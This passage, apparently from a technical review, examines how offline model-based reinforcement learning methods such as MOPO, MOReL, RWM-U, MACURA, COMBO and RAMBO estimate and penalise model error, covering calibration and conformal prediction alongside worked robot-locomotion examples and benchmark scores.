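| Stumble | −0.20, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Steep slope | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00007 |

MOPO's estimate is the largest variance that any member predicts, so it does not measure disagreement. It is highest on gravel, where the average prediction is almost exact, because gravel makes the outcome noisy. It barely separates a stumble from a steady trot. Yu and colleagues wanted an estimate that reflected both kinds of uncertainty, and they took the largest value to be cautious. This choice probably does less harm on their benchmark than on gravel, because the benchmark's simulated robots move without random noise. A large predicted variance near the data therefore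 mostly reflects a poor fit.

With a threshold of 0.1, MOReL labels the slip and the stumble unknown and the other three situations known. RWM-U ranks the five situations in the same order as MOReL but squares the differences. The members disagree twice as much about the stumble as about the slip, so the stumble's penalty is four times as large. All three estimates give the steep slope the same low value as the steady trot, although the model's error on the slope is 0.5.

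### Scores on recorded data

In 2020 the usual test for offline methods was D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert. On 12 data sets covering three robots, MOPO averaged 36.7, while MBPO, trained offline without a penalty, averaged 23.5. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty helped. But individual scores were noisy, and on one data set MOPO scored 63.3 with a standard deviation of 38.0 over six runs.

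The exception was the hopping robot with expert data, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0. Kidambi and colleagues reported 108.7 for MOReL on that data set, but MOReL also trains its policy with a different algorithm, so its higher score can't be attributed to its error estimate alone. Methods that learn without a model did better than MOPO on recordings from a single half-trained policy. On one such data set, with a simulated two-legged walker, the best of them scored 81.3 and MOPO 17.8. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these recordings vary too little for a model to generalise.

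Two further tasks show more clearly that a graded penalty lets MOPO find behaviour better than anything in its data, which a method confined to imitation could not do. Yu and colleagues took recordings of half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it also had to jump. Under the new reward, the best recorded run scored 1,809, MBPO 2,971 and MOPO 4,017. They also took recordings of a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead and rewarded it for running at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run scored 2,312, MOPO 2,531 and MBPO only 14.

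### An ensemble on a real quadruped

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) extended this approach from benchmarks to two robots, the quadruped ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. They describe this as the first use of uncertainty-penalised offline learning for full-scale tasks on a physical robot. On their ETH Zurich project page, they argue that earlier offline methods avoided accumulating error by keeping rollouts short, and that this doesn't work for real locomotion. Their model, RWM-U, uses rollouts of 100 steps.

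RWM-U is one recurrent network with five small output networks, or *heads*, instead of five separate models. The recurrent part summarises the recent history, and each head turns that summary into a mean and a variance for the next state. The model is trained to match eight consecutive recorded steps while taking its own predictions as input, so it learns to correct for its earlier errors. Training on 6 million transitions takes about an hour on one consumer graphics card.

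In a rollout, the average of the five means becomes the next state. Li and colleagues show that on ANYmal D, the variance of the means grew during the rollout much as the prediction error did. This is encouraging, but any quantity that grows with the number of steps would show the same pattern. A policy needs the estimate to distinguish good predictions from bad ones at the same step.

All five heads also continue from the same averaged state. The estimate at step 50 therefore measures only the heads' disagreement about that step, not how far five separate rollouts would have drifted apart. In the PETS example, where separate rollouts reach a spread of 1.0 after 100 steps, heads that restart from a common state at each step would still have a spread of 0.01. RWM-U's estimate can grow only if the imagined states or their history become less like the data.

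In simulation, Li and colleagues compared policies on a robot arm and both walking robots, using four kinds of data set. Without the penalty, policies did well on the arm when the data were broad enough, but the walking robots collided and fell. Adding the penalty enabled them to walk. Li and colleagues then trained policies for the real quadruped on mixtures of simulated and real transitions. The table gives the scores on the real robot.

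| Policy | Score on hardware |
|---|---|
| RWM-U, 1 million simulated transitions | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| RWM-U, 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| RWM-U, 600,000 simulated and 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| RWM-U, 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| Policy that collected the real data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Policy trained directly in a tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The best mixture clearly beat the policy that collected the data and slightly beat the one from the tuned simulator. Penalty weights that were too low or too high failed on hardware in the same ways as in simulation. These results are the best evidence that disagreement can guide a policy on a real machine, but the experiment didn't include a comparison with a different error estimate.

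The decline with more real data is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to the lack of failures and other risky moments in the real recordings. The real data also lack the contact labels that the simulated data include and the reward calculation uses. Because the total stays at a million transitions, every added real transition also replaces a simulated one, and it's impossible to tell from the scores which of these caused the decline. The team also reports collecting only about 200,000 real transitions, so the last two mixtures must repeat some of them or include recordings that the paper doesn't describe.

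Whatever the cause, the ensemble did not make up for the narrower data. If failures are missing from the data, an ideal penalty would keep the robot away from them, and the trained policy would resemble the one that collected the data, which scored 0.79. With 600,000 real transitions, the trained policy scored 0.59.

### Stopping where the members disagree

MBPO uses the same rollout length from every state, although a model can be accurate for fifty steps from one state and for two from another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) introduces MACURA, which checks the disagreement at every imagined transition and ends the rollout as soon as it passes a threshold.

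MACURA compares the members' full Gaussian predictions, pair by pair, and averages the results. If two members predict means that differ by $\delta$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their measure equals

$$\frac{\delta^2}{8\sigma^2} .$$

A difference of 0.04 thus counts as 0.005 when the predicted noise is 0.2 and as 0.5 when it is 0.02. Total variation distance behaves similarly, since two narrow distributions overlap less than two wide ones with the same gap between their means. But the measure depends on the predicted variance, and far from the data that variance is arbitrary. If all members wrongly predict a lot of noise there, a large difference between their means will look small.

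MACURA uses a threshold similar to MOReL's, but it stops generating imagined data beyond that threshold without penalizing the policy. The policy can therefore still head for the uncertain region, which is acceptable when the learner can collect real data there, as MACURA does. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that MACURA learned from less data than earlier methods of this type on standard simulated robots and reached higher final performance.

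Checking each step separately doesn't remove the accumulated error. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that if the total variation error is at most $\kappa$ throughout the trusted region, the return over the $n$ steps before a rollout leaves it is off by at most

$$2r_{\max}\,\kappa\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}(t+1)\gamma^t .$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\kappa=0.01$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem allows a gap of about 1.0 over ten steps, in a return that can't exceed 9.6, and a gap of 54 over a hundred steps, in a return that can't exceed 63. A rollout that stays just below the threshold throughout passes every check and can still be badly wrong at the end. The theorem also requires the real trajectory to stay in the trusted region, but MACURA checks only the model's trajectory because nobody can observe the real one during an imagined rollout.

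### When all the members are wrong together

The theorems behind MOPO and MOReL need an estimate that is at least as large as the error, and disagreement provides a limit in the opposite direction. If $f$ is the true average outcome, then

$$\frac1B\sum_i(\mu_i-f)^2=(\bar\mu-f)^2+\frac1B\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The left side is the members' average squared error. The first term on the right is the squared error that the members share, which can have any size. The second is their disagreement, which can be computed without knowing $f$. For the stumble in the table, the equation is $0.42=0.36+0.06$, and for the steep slope it is $0.25007=0.25+0.00007$. Two members that differ by 0.6 can't both be closer than 0.3 to the truth, so disagreement proves that some member is wrong. But members that agree can still have an error of any size, and on the steep slope nearly all of the error is shared.

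Ensemble members can share an error because none of them can represent the true dynamics. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to $|x|$, fits to resampled data would have a spread below 0.001 at $x=1$, although the line is wrong there by 0.5. Frauenknecht and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each network can represent the true dynamics accurately, and then treat sufficient agreement as a sign of accuracy.

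That assumption is not enough where data are missing. Five networks may all be able to represent a steep slope, but if every recording comes from flat ground, they can all predict the flat-ground speed on the slope. Resampling can't help, because it only draws from the same recordings. RWM-U's shared recurrent network can also cause false agreement. If it gives a new situation nearly the same summary as a familiar one, all five heads receive nearly the same input as in the familiar one and will tend to agree.

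*MOPO* supports its use of ensembles with a 1981 result by Bickel and Freedman on the consistency of the bootstrap, as do Li and colleagues. *MOPO* describes it as a result about estimating a population mean. The result doesn't imply that neural networks will disagree where they have no data.

Users reply that a penalty needs to rank state-action pairs correctly by error more than it needs the right scale, since the penalty weight can correct a constant scaling error. In MOReL, only the ranking matters once someone has found a good threshold, because any two estimates that rank all state-action pairs identically can produce the same known region.

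When a penalty is summed along a rollout, the error estimate has to be roughly proportional to the harm the error does, and ranking individual steps correctly is not enough. Suppose one path contains a single step with a disagreement of 0.6, and another contains five steps with 0.2 each. Adding the disagreements gives 0.6 and 1.0, so the first path gets the smaller penalty. Adding their squares, as RWM-U does up to a constant, gives 0.36 and 0.20, so the second path gets the smaller penalty. The two methods rank individual steps identically but rank these paths differently, whatever weight the penalty is given.

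The reply also doesn't deal with errors that the models share, because these make the ranking itself wrong. In the table, the steep slope ties with the steady trot as the safest situation. Raising the penalty weight would push a policy away from slips and stumbles and, if anything, toward the slope. Singh's audit of RWM-U on the quadruped is one of the few independent tests of how often this happens in practice.

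## Measuring error on held-out data and calibrating to it

Engineers can hold out some recorded transitions from training, compare the model's predictions with what happened, and use the differences to set the size of the error estimate. This works for any model and also detects misspecification. Even a single held-out transition can reveal a mistake that all members of an ensemble share, which their disagreement doesn't show.

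### Modelling the residuals

The idea is older than learned simulators. In system identification, the branch of control engineering that fits models to measurements, Ljung, and later Reinelt, Garulli and Ljung, developed a method called *model error modelling*. The engineer fits a second model, the error model, to predict the original model's residuals from the inputs. *Model Error Models* (2005), a help page for MATLAB's identification toolbox, recommends this as a complement to the usual checks on residuals. If the inputs help to predict the residuals, the original model is missing something. The toolbox can plot the error by frequency with a band of three standard deviations. Such a plot might show that a motor model is reliable for slow movements but wrong for fast ones.

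An error model that predicts the sign of the error can also be used to correct the original model's predictions. If the quadruped turns 0.3 radians per second faster than predicted on every left turn, adding 0.3 to those predictions removes the error. Control engineers may still keep the original model, because they want a simple one for designing the controller, and treat the error model as uncertainty that the controller must tolerate. Making the correction is better for anyone who only wants good predictions. Once the sign of the remaining errors is unpredictable, only their magnitude is left to estimate.

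The size of a residual can be predictable even when its sign isn't. After correction, the residuals might be around ±0.01 on level ground and ±0.3 on gravel, and a model fitted to the squared residuals could learn the difference. But squared residuals include noise, so this estimate will be large on gravel even if the dynamics model predicts the mean outcome there perfectly. The estimates from the methods below also include noise, because those methods calibrate predictions against noisy outcomes.

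### Recalibrating the predicted distribution

A probabilistic model predicts its own uncertainty, which can be corrected using held-out data. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) calls a model *calibrated* if events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. For a continuous quantity such as forward speed, 90% of outcomes should fall below the predicted 90th percentile, and likewise for every other percentile.

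One calibration method splits the recordings into a training set and a calibration set, and trains the model on the training set only. For each calibration transition, it finds the percentile of the predicted distribution at which the real outcome fell. It then fits a curve $R$ that maps each stated probability $p$ to the share of calibration outcomes whose percentile was below $p$.

Suppose the model predicts a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 when the true standard deviation is 0.02. Only 74% of outcomes then fall below the model's 90th percentile, so $R(0.90)=0.74$. $R(p)$ reaches 0.90 at $p=0.995$, so the recalibrated model puts its 90th percentile where the original put its 99.5th.

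Malik and colleagues added this step to a version of PETS and refitted the curve after every trial, separately for each state variable. On half-cheetah, they report near-optimal performance after about 180,000 steps, half the data that the previous leading method needed. They also tested recalibration on ordering perishable stock for a supermarket chain, using sales records for 100 items. The uncalibrated planner ordered too little, and recalibration cut the total of wasted units and unmet demand from 20,506 to 16,793, a drop of 18% (although they put it at 14%).

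Malik and colleagues also prove that a policy's value in a calibrated model equals its real value. This result is too weak to replace the simulation lemma, because the value is an average over the states that the policy itself visits, and the model has to be calibrated on those states. A model that ignores the current state and always predicts the policy's long-run distribution of states is calibrated on them. It gets the average value right, but every action looks equally good in it. Malik and colleagues accept that a useful model must also be *sharp*, meaning that its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and that a miscalibrated model can still be effective if it ranks actions correctly.

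### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration of this kind is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. *Conformal prediction* comes with a guarantee for any number of held-out transitions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the commonly used split version. Train the model on one part of the data, compute its absolute errors on $n$ held-out transitions and sort them. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the error with rank

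$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil ,$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up. The interval for a new prediction is $\hat f(s,a)\pm\hat q$.

With 99 held-out errors and a target of 90%, the rank is $0.9\times100=90$. If the 90th smallest error is 0.08 metres per second, every predicted speed gets an interval of ±0.08.

This works if the new transition and the 99 held-out ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so with probability 90% it is among the 90 smallest and therefore no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. The argument assumes nothing about the network, the noise or the dynamics. A finite threshold requires at least 9 held-out errors for 90% coverage and at least 999 for 99.9%. With only eight errors, 90% coverage would require the ninth smallest, which does not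 exist, so the threshold is infinite.

Steps within a run share the same terrain and battery, so they are rarely exchangeable with steps from a later run. An engineer can instead hold out 99 whole runs and record the largest error in each. If the runs are exchangeable, the 90th smallest of these 99 errors bounds the error throughout a new run with 90% probability. This requires more data than holding out 99 individual steps.

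Written out, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big\{Y_{n+1}\in\hat C(X_{n+1})\big\}\ge1-\alpha ,$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new state and action, $Y_{n+1}$ the outcome and $\hat C$ the interval. The probability averages over the held-out data as well as over the new transition. For a particular set of 99 errors, the real coverage typically lies within about 3 percentage points of 90%. The average over states matters more. If 90% of steps are steady trotting and the intervals always contain the outcome there, they can miss on every single stumble and the guarantee still holds.

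The basic threshold is also the same at every state, so it can't help steer a policy. The usual remedy is to divide each held-out error by an existing estimate $u(s,a)$, such as ensemble disagreement, and apply the rank rule to the ratios. This gives a threshold $\hat q$ and the interval $\hat f\pm\hat q\,u$. The procedure corrects the scale of $u$ but doesn't change how it ranks state-action pairs.

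In the earlier example of five invented predictions, Estimate A was ten times too small and Estimate B ranked the errors almost backwards. For 80% coverage with five errors, the rule requires the largest ratio, which is 10 for A and 4.5 for B. Both estimates then cover all five errors, but the average half-width is 0.40 for A and 1.8 for B. B's interval is still narrowest at the worst prediction.

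### Why coverage at every state is out of reach

A policy in training seeks out particular states, so a learner would like the 90% to hold at each of them:

$$\Pr\big\{Y_{n+1}\in\hat C(X_{n+1})\,\big|\,X_{n+1}=x\big\}\ge1-\alpha\quad\text{for almost every }x .$$

Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee coverage at each individual state for every possible distribution and still give useful intervals. In the version that Barber and colleagues state, any method with this guarantee produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every state, except states that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

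The proof works because the data can't rule out unexpected outcomes in a region too small to have been sampled. Suppose there are 1,000 recorded transitions, and a ball around a state $x$ is so small that a random transition falls inside with probability one in a million. Suppose also that a second world is identical except inside the ball, where outcomes are spread evenly between $-M$ and $M$. The chance that at least one of the recorded transitions falls in the ball is at most 0.1%, so the two worlds almost always produce the same data and the method returns the same intervals. In the second world, the interval at $x$ has to contain 90% of the range from $-M$ to $M$ on average. In the original world, its average length must therefore be at least $0.899\times2M$. Since $M$ can be as large as we like, the expected length is infinite.

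If the outcomes are bounded, the same argument gives an interval that covers about 90% of the physically possible range. The exception for recurring states explains why counting visits works for a small table of states, where the learner can return to a state as often as it needs.

MOPO's theorem requires an error estimate that is valid at every state and action, which held-out data cannot provide without further assumptions about the system. Separating the noise from the outcomes wouldn't remove the need for such assumptions, since *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for intervals around the average outcome.

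Barber and colleagues prove that it is hardly any easier to settle for 90% coverage in every group of states that makes up at least 1% of the data. A trivial way to achieve this is to require 99.9% coverage overall. The intervals then miss 0.1% of the time, and even if all those misses fall in one group with a 1% share, that group still has 90% coverage. No method can guarantee the same coverage with intervals that are much shorter on average. Going from 90% to 99.9% coverage doubles the width of the intervals if errors are Gaussian, and can widen them far more if errors are heavy-tailed, as those from falls and collisions probably are.

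### Groups, local scales and smoothness

The impossibility result concerns arbitrary groups. Applying the rank rule separately to a few groups fixed in advance, such as level ground, gravel and ice, guarantees coverage within each. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) uses a decision tree to form the groups. The tree splits situations by the robot's velocity, its action and a compressed camera view of the ground ahead, so as to separate large errors from small ones. A separate part of the held-out data then sets each group's threshold, because reusing the data that shaped the groups would break exchangeability.

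They tested this on a simulated point mass that accelerates across a plane. The dynamics model is right on normal ground but wrong on slippery ground, where the true system amplifies motion by a factor of 1.3. For each of four maps, they calibrated the group thresholds on the other three. The single threshold in the table used data from the test map itself, which gave it an advantage. Region size is relative to the smallest region of the same shape that would reach 90%.

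| Calibration | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Region size, normal | Region size, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| One threshold | 100% | 62–72% | 41–53 | 0.7–0.9 |
| One threshold per group | 91% | 91–94% | 1.0–1.05 | 1.1–1.15 |

The single threshold met its guarantee on average, but it was far too conservative on normal ground and not conservative enough on slippery ground. The group thresholds were close to ideal on both, even on a map they had no data from. But the calibration data included slippery ground, and the method can recognise ice from camera images only if it has data from earlier driving on ice. The guarantee also covers only one step. For longer plans, Marques and Berenson chain the calibrated steps together and claim no guarantee for the result.

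Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues give a method that guarantees coverage in every ball of states that holds at least a share $\delta$ of the data. It uses the widest interval that any such ball requires. Their proof that the intervals stay reasonably narrow requires $\delta n/\ln^2 n$ to be much larger than the number of variables plus one. For the quadruped, which has 57 variables, using all 180,000 real transitions and balls that hold 1% of the data gives a ratio of 12, but it would need to be much larger than 58.

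Another approach is to let the size and shape of the region vary continuously. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a world model that learns from camera images. The model compresses each image into a short vector and predicts the next vector. An extra network predicts a covariance matrix $\Sigma(s,a)$ for the error $e$, which gives an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where errors tend to be larger. Because this network may not be calibrated, the paper computes $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$ on held-out transitions and uses the rank rule to set one factor that scales every ellipsoid.

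To cover a plan of $T$ steps with failure probability $\delta$, Nath and colleagues allow each step a failure probability of $\delta/T$. For 20 steps and 95% confidence, that is 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 held-out transitions. The planner then searches for actions that keep the robot safe for all errors inside the ellipsoids. They report that this improved both safety and success at reaching goals in vision-based tasks. Coverage still holds only on average over states, so the scaled ellipsoids can be too small wherever the covariance network is wrong.

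Coverage at each state becomes possible in the limit of unlimited data if the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly from one state to the next. The learner can then use held-out errors near $x$ to estimate errors at $x$, and shrink the neighbourhood as data accumulate. Smoothness rules out the unexpected behaviour in the tiny ball, but it is also the assumption behind Lipschitz constants and kernels. With a finite data set, somebody again has to specify how smooth the system is.

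### A new policy changes the errors

Even average coverage requires new transitions to resemble the held-out ones. Transitions from a newly trained policy usually don't, because the policy changes the mix of states and actions, although the system's response to a given state and action stays the same.

Suppose the data policy walks straight 80% of the time and turns 20%. Of 99 held-out errors, 80 come from walking straight and 19 from turning, and every turning error is larger than every straight-line error. The threshold, the 90th smallest error, is then the tenth smallest turning error. It covers all straight steps and half the turns, which is 90% of steps, as guaranteed. If a new policy turns 60% of the time, the same threshold covers only $0.4+0.6\times0.5=70\%$ of its steps.

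*Weighted* conformal prediction repairs this by counting each held-out error in proportion to how much more often its situation occurs under the new policy. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, show that for a change of policy the weight is

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)} ,$$

where $d$ is how often each policy visits the state and $\pi$ how often it chooses the action there. This is the ratio whose largest value Ross and Bagnell used as their mismatch factor. The threshold is the error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, and the total includes the new transition's own weight, as if its error were infinite.

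In the example, each turning error has a weight of $0.6/0.2=3$ and each straight-line error has a weight of $0.4/0.8=0.5$. For a new turn, the weights total $80\times0.5+19\times3+3=100$. The accumulated weight passes 90 at the 17th smallest turning error. Setting the threshold there covers 85% of turns and brings overall coverage back to 91%. However, weighting reduces the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, from 99 to 49, so the threshold is about as uncertain as one from half the data.

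Mittal and Gupta tested this on a published world model that predicts features of the next camera image for a Franka robot arm. They had 192 real transitions from 15 episodes of picking, pushing and folding. The model's errors were larger when the arm moved farther, so they drew calibration data mostly from small movements and test data mostly from large ones. They varied the severity of this mismatch over four levels and set a target of 90%. To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs, which requires the states and actions of the new policy but not the outcomes.

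| Severity of the shift | Coverage without weights | With learned weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size under the strong shift from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8%. Their theorem shows that wrong weights, such as the capped ones, reduce guaranteed coverage by at most the total variation distance between the new policy's true distribution and the one the weights imply. With the learned weights, that distance was only 0.9%.

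This was close to the best case for learned weights. The shift depended only on the size of the movement, and the classifier received exactly that number. Calibration and test data were also repeated draws from the same 192 transitions, and no new policy controlled the arm. The drop from 90% to 55% is more informative, because changing how often the arm makes large movements was enough to cause it.

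An offline learner would find the weights much harder to obtain, because it knows the new policy's action probabilities but not which states the real system will visit under that policy. It can predict those states from imagined rollouts, but these contain the model errors it is trying to measure. Where the new policy enters states that aren't in the data, no finite weight can make up for the missing data. Held-out data also can't be used to measure the size of errors in events too rare to have been recorded. Training changes the policy thousands of times, and each version needs its own weights. If the algorithm picks the policy with the best calibrated return, it will favour policies whose thresholds came out too small by chance, so a 90% guarantee for each policy separately doesn't carry over to the one it picks.

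After the first step of a rollout, the model predicts from imagined states, where an interval calibrated on real states may not hold. One can instead calibrate separately at each horizon by comparing whole imagined rollouts with recorded runs, as Singh does for RWM-U's ensemble, but the result applies only to the policy that produced those runs.

*Adaptive* conformal methods, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, need no weights. They adjust the interval while the system runs, widening it after every miss and narrowing it slightly after every hit. For a target of 90%, each miss moves the setting nine times as far as each hit, so the two balance and the share of misses approaches 10% in the long run, even if the policy or the terrain keeps changing. Marques and Berenson point out that guarantees of this kind are asymptotic and don't depend on the input, so a robot can still have all its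 misses during stumbles. The method also needs the real outcome after each prediction, which an imagined rollout can't provide.

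## Policy learning without an error estimate at every state

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argue that offline learning doesn't need to know the model's error at every state. Yu had also led the work on MOPO, whose penalty depends on such an estimate. The COMBO paper calls these estimates difficult and unreliable for complex data sets and deep networks. As evidence, it compares MOPO's estimate with the model's true error on two tasks and finds that the estimate predicts the error poorly. (The comparison doesn't cover estimates based on disagreement between members.)

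### Lowering values where recordings are rare

COMBO changes the *critic*, a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The policy learns to pick actions with a high $Q$. Ordinary training moves $Q(s,a)$ toward a *target*, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The transitions come partly from the recordings and partly from short model rollouts. COMBO adds one term to the critic's loss:

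$$\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{d}[Q]\big),$$

where $\rho(s,a)$ is the share of the rollouts at each state-action pair and $d(s,a)$ the share of the recordings. Minimising this term lowers $Q$ on imagined pairs and raises it on recorded ones.

If the critic is a table with one entry per pair, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows the exact effect. Each update subtracts

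$$\beta\,\frac{\rho-d}{f\,d+(1-f)\,\rho}$$

from the target, where $f$ is the share of recorded transitions in the training mix. With $f=0.5$, the usual setting, this is $2\beta(\rho-d)/(\rho+d)$, which always lies between $-2\beta$ and $2\beta$. The table shows invented shares for a walking robot.

| Situation | Share of recordings | Share of rollouts | Subtracted from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
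| Steady trot | 80% | 50% | $-0.46\,\beta$ |
| Loose gravel | 19% | 19% | 0 |
| Slip | 1% | 11% | $1.67\,\beta$ |
| Steep slope | 0% | 20% | $2\,\beta$ |

In the earlier ensemble example, the steep slope got the same low error estimate as the steady trot. COMBO gives the slope the largest possible penalty, $2\beta$, because the recordings contain no slopes. It would subtract the same amount if the model were perfect there, since the formula doesn't contain the model's error. A real critic is also a network rather than a table, and if it can't distinguish a slope from a trot, lowering the value of one and raising the value of the other will largely cancel out.

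Yu and colleagues prove that for a large enough $\beta$, the critic's value, averaged over starting states, is at most the policy's true return. The average penalty over the rollouts is positive whenever $\rho$ and $d$ differ ($0.35\,\beta$ per step in the table), so a large $\beta$ can outweigh any overvaluation caused by the model. The proof treats the critic as a table and assumes that the error in observed frequencies shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, as in the counting bounds. The bound holds only on average, and COMBO can overrate individual states because the same penalty averages $-0.35\,\beta$ over the recordings. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the model-free method that COMBO extends, underrates every recorded state, apart from sampling error.

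A second theorem compares the trained policy with the one that collected the data. The trained policy can be worse by at most a sampling term plus a multiple of the model's error, minus $\beta C/(1-\gamma)$. $C$ is the difference between the two policies' average penalties before multiplying by $\beta$, and the theorem assumes it is positive. The paper suggests making $\beta$ large enough for the last term to outweigh the others. This can't work indefinitely, because returns are bounded. Increasing $\beta$ moves the trained policy closer to the recorded data, which shrinks $C$.

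COMBO averaged 66.8 and CQL 54.9 on the 12 D4RL data sets where MOPO averaged 36.7. But MOReL, which relies on ensemble disagreement, averaged 64.4, so these scores don't show that avoiding error estimates is better. COMBO had a clearer advantage when the task differed from the one in the recordings. On the jumping task from *MOPO*, it scored 5,309, against 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. In another test, the recordings showed a robot arm opening a door, but the policies were rewarded for closing it. COMBO's policies succeeded 98% of the time, MOPO's 66%, MOReL's 43% and CQL's 37%.

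Performance also depends on which values the critic lowers. CQL lowers them only for unseen actions in recorded states. When Yu and colleagues simply added model rollouts to CQL's training data, the resulting policy closed the door 63% of the time.

### Training the model against the policy

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, make the model itself pessimistic. Their method, RAMBO, alternates between improving the policy inside the model and changing the model so that this policy does worse. The model's loss is

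$$\lambda\,\hat J(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\ln\hat P(s'|s,a)\big].$$

The second term keeps the model close to the recordings. To reduce the first term, the algorithm simulates transitions and compares the value of each outcome with the average expected from that state and action. It then shifts probability from the better outcomes to the worse ones.

Suppose every run passes once through a certain state-action pair, where the robot either stays up or falls, and a fall costs 50 points. The pair makes up a share $d$ of the recordings, and the robot never fell there. If the model gives a fall the probability $q$, the part of the loss that depends on $q$ is

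$$-50\,\lambda\,q-d\,\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=1-d/(50\lambda)$, or at $q=0$ if $d$ exceeds $50\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.0003$, the weight RAMBO usually uses, the threshold is 1.5% of the recordings. (RAMBO rescales values before applying the weight, so its actual thresholds differ.)

| Share of recordings | Predicted probability of a fall |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
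| None | 100% |

The guarantee behind RAMBO comes from Uehara and Sun. They consider every model whose squared total variation distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the recordings, is at most $\xi$. The learner rates each policy by its lowest return in any of these models and chooses the policy with the highest rating. If the set contains the true dynamics, a policy's rating can't exceed its real return. The learner therefore needs only one number, an average error over the recordings, and no bound on the error elsewhere. If the model class contains the true dynamics, there is a bound on how far the chosen policy falls short of any other policy, and it depends on how well the recordings represent the other policy's path. As in MOPO's theorem, the bound doesn't depend on the chosen policy's own path.

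RAMBO only approximates this scheme. It replaces $\xi$ with a fixed weight, and its alternating updates may not find the worst model in the set, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the algorithm.

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on updated versions of the same 12 data sets. It averaged 68.9, compared with 64.4 for MOReL, 64.1 for COMBO and 64.0 for CQL. But they had tried three settings on each data set and reported the best result, and finding the best setting this way requires trials in the true environment. When they chose the setting from the offline data alone, the average was 65.5, with a standard deviation of about 3, so RAMBO's lead over the other three methods could be noise.

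Without the adversarial updates, RAMBO averaged 57.9, so the updates helped overall, although on 4 of the 12 data sets the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which turns them off. More surprisingly, this version has no pessimism in the model but scored far above MOPO's 34.5, so other parts of the implementation must matter a great deal. For instance, RAMBO first trains its policy to imitate the recordings.

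Both methods did badly at guiding a simulated robot through a maze with a reward only at the goal. RAMBO averaged 11 and COMBO 23, while the best method without a dynamics model averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in a model may be too aggressive and run into walls.

### Measuring only the errors that change a value

COMBO and RAMBO treat predictions as suspect where data are missing, whether or not an error there would affect the policy. Another approach is to measure a model's error by its effect on value. Suppose a robot's true next state has a position of 5.0 metres and a tilt of 0.10 radians, and the value of a state is $100-400\times|\text{tilt}|$, regardless of position.

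| | Position | Tilt | Squared state error | Value | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5.0 | 0.10 | | 60 | |
| Model A | 6.0 | 0.10 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Model B | 5.0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 80 | +20 |

Ordinary training selects Model B because its squared error is 400 times smaller. But Model A is better for training a policy, because its one-metre error does not change the value.

*Value-aware model learning*, which Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains the model to predict values correctly instead of states. As Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, point out, it still averages the error over the recordings, and a new policy may go elsewhere. Their own loss adds a weight $w$ to shift that average:

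$$\mathcal{L}(w,V,\hat P)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[w(s,a)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s\sim\hat P}[V(\tilde s)]-V(s')\big)\Big],$$

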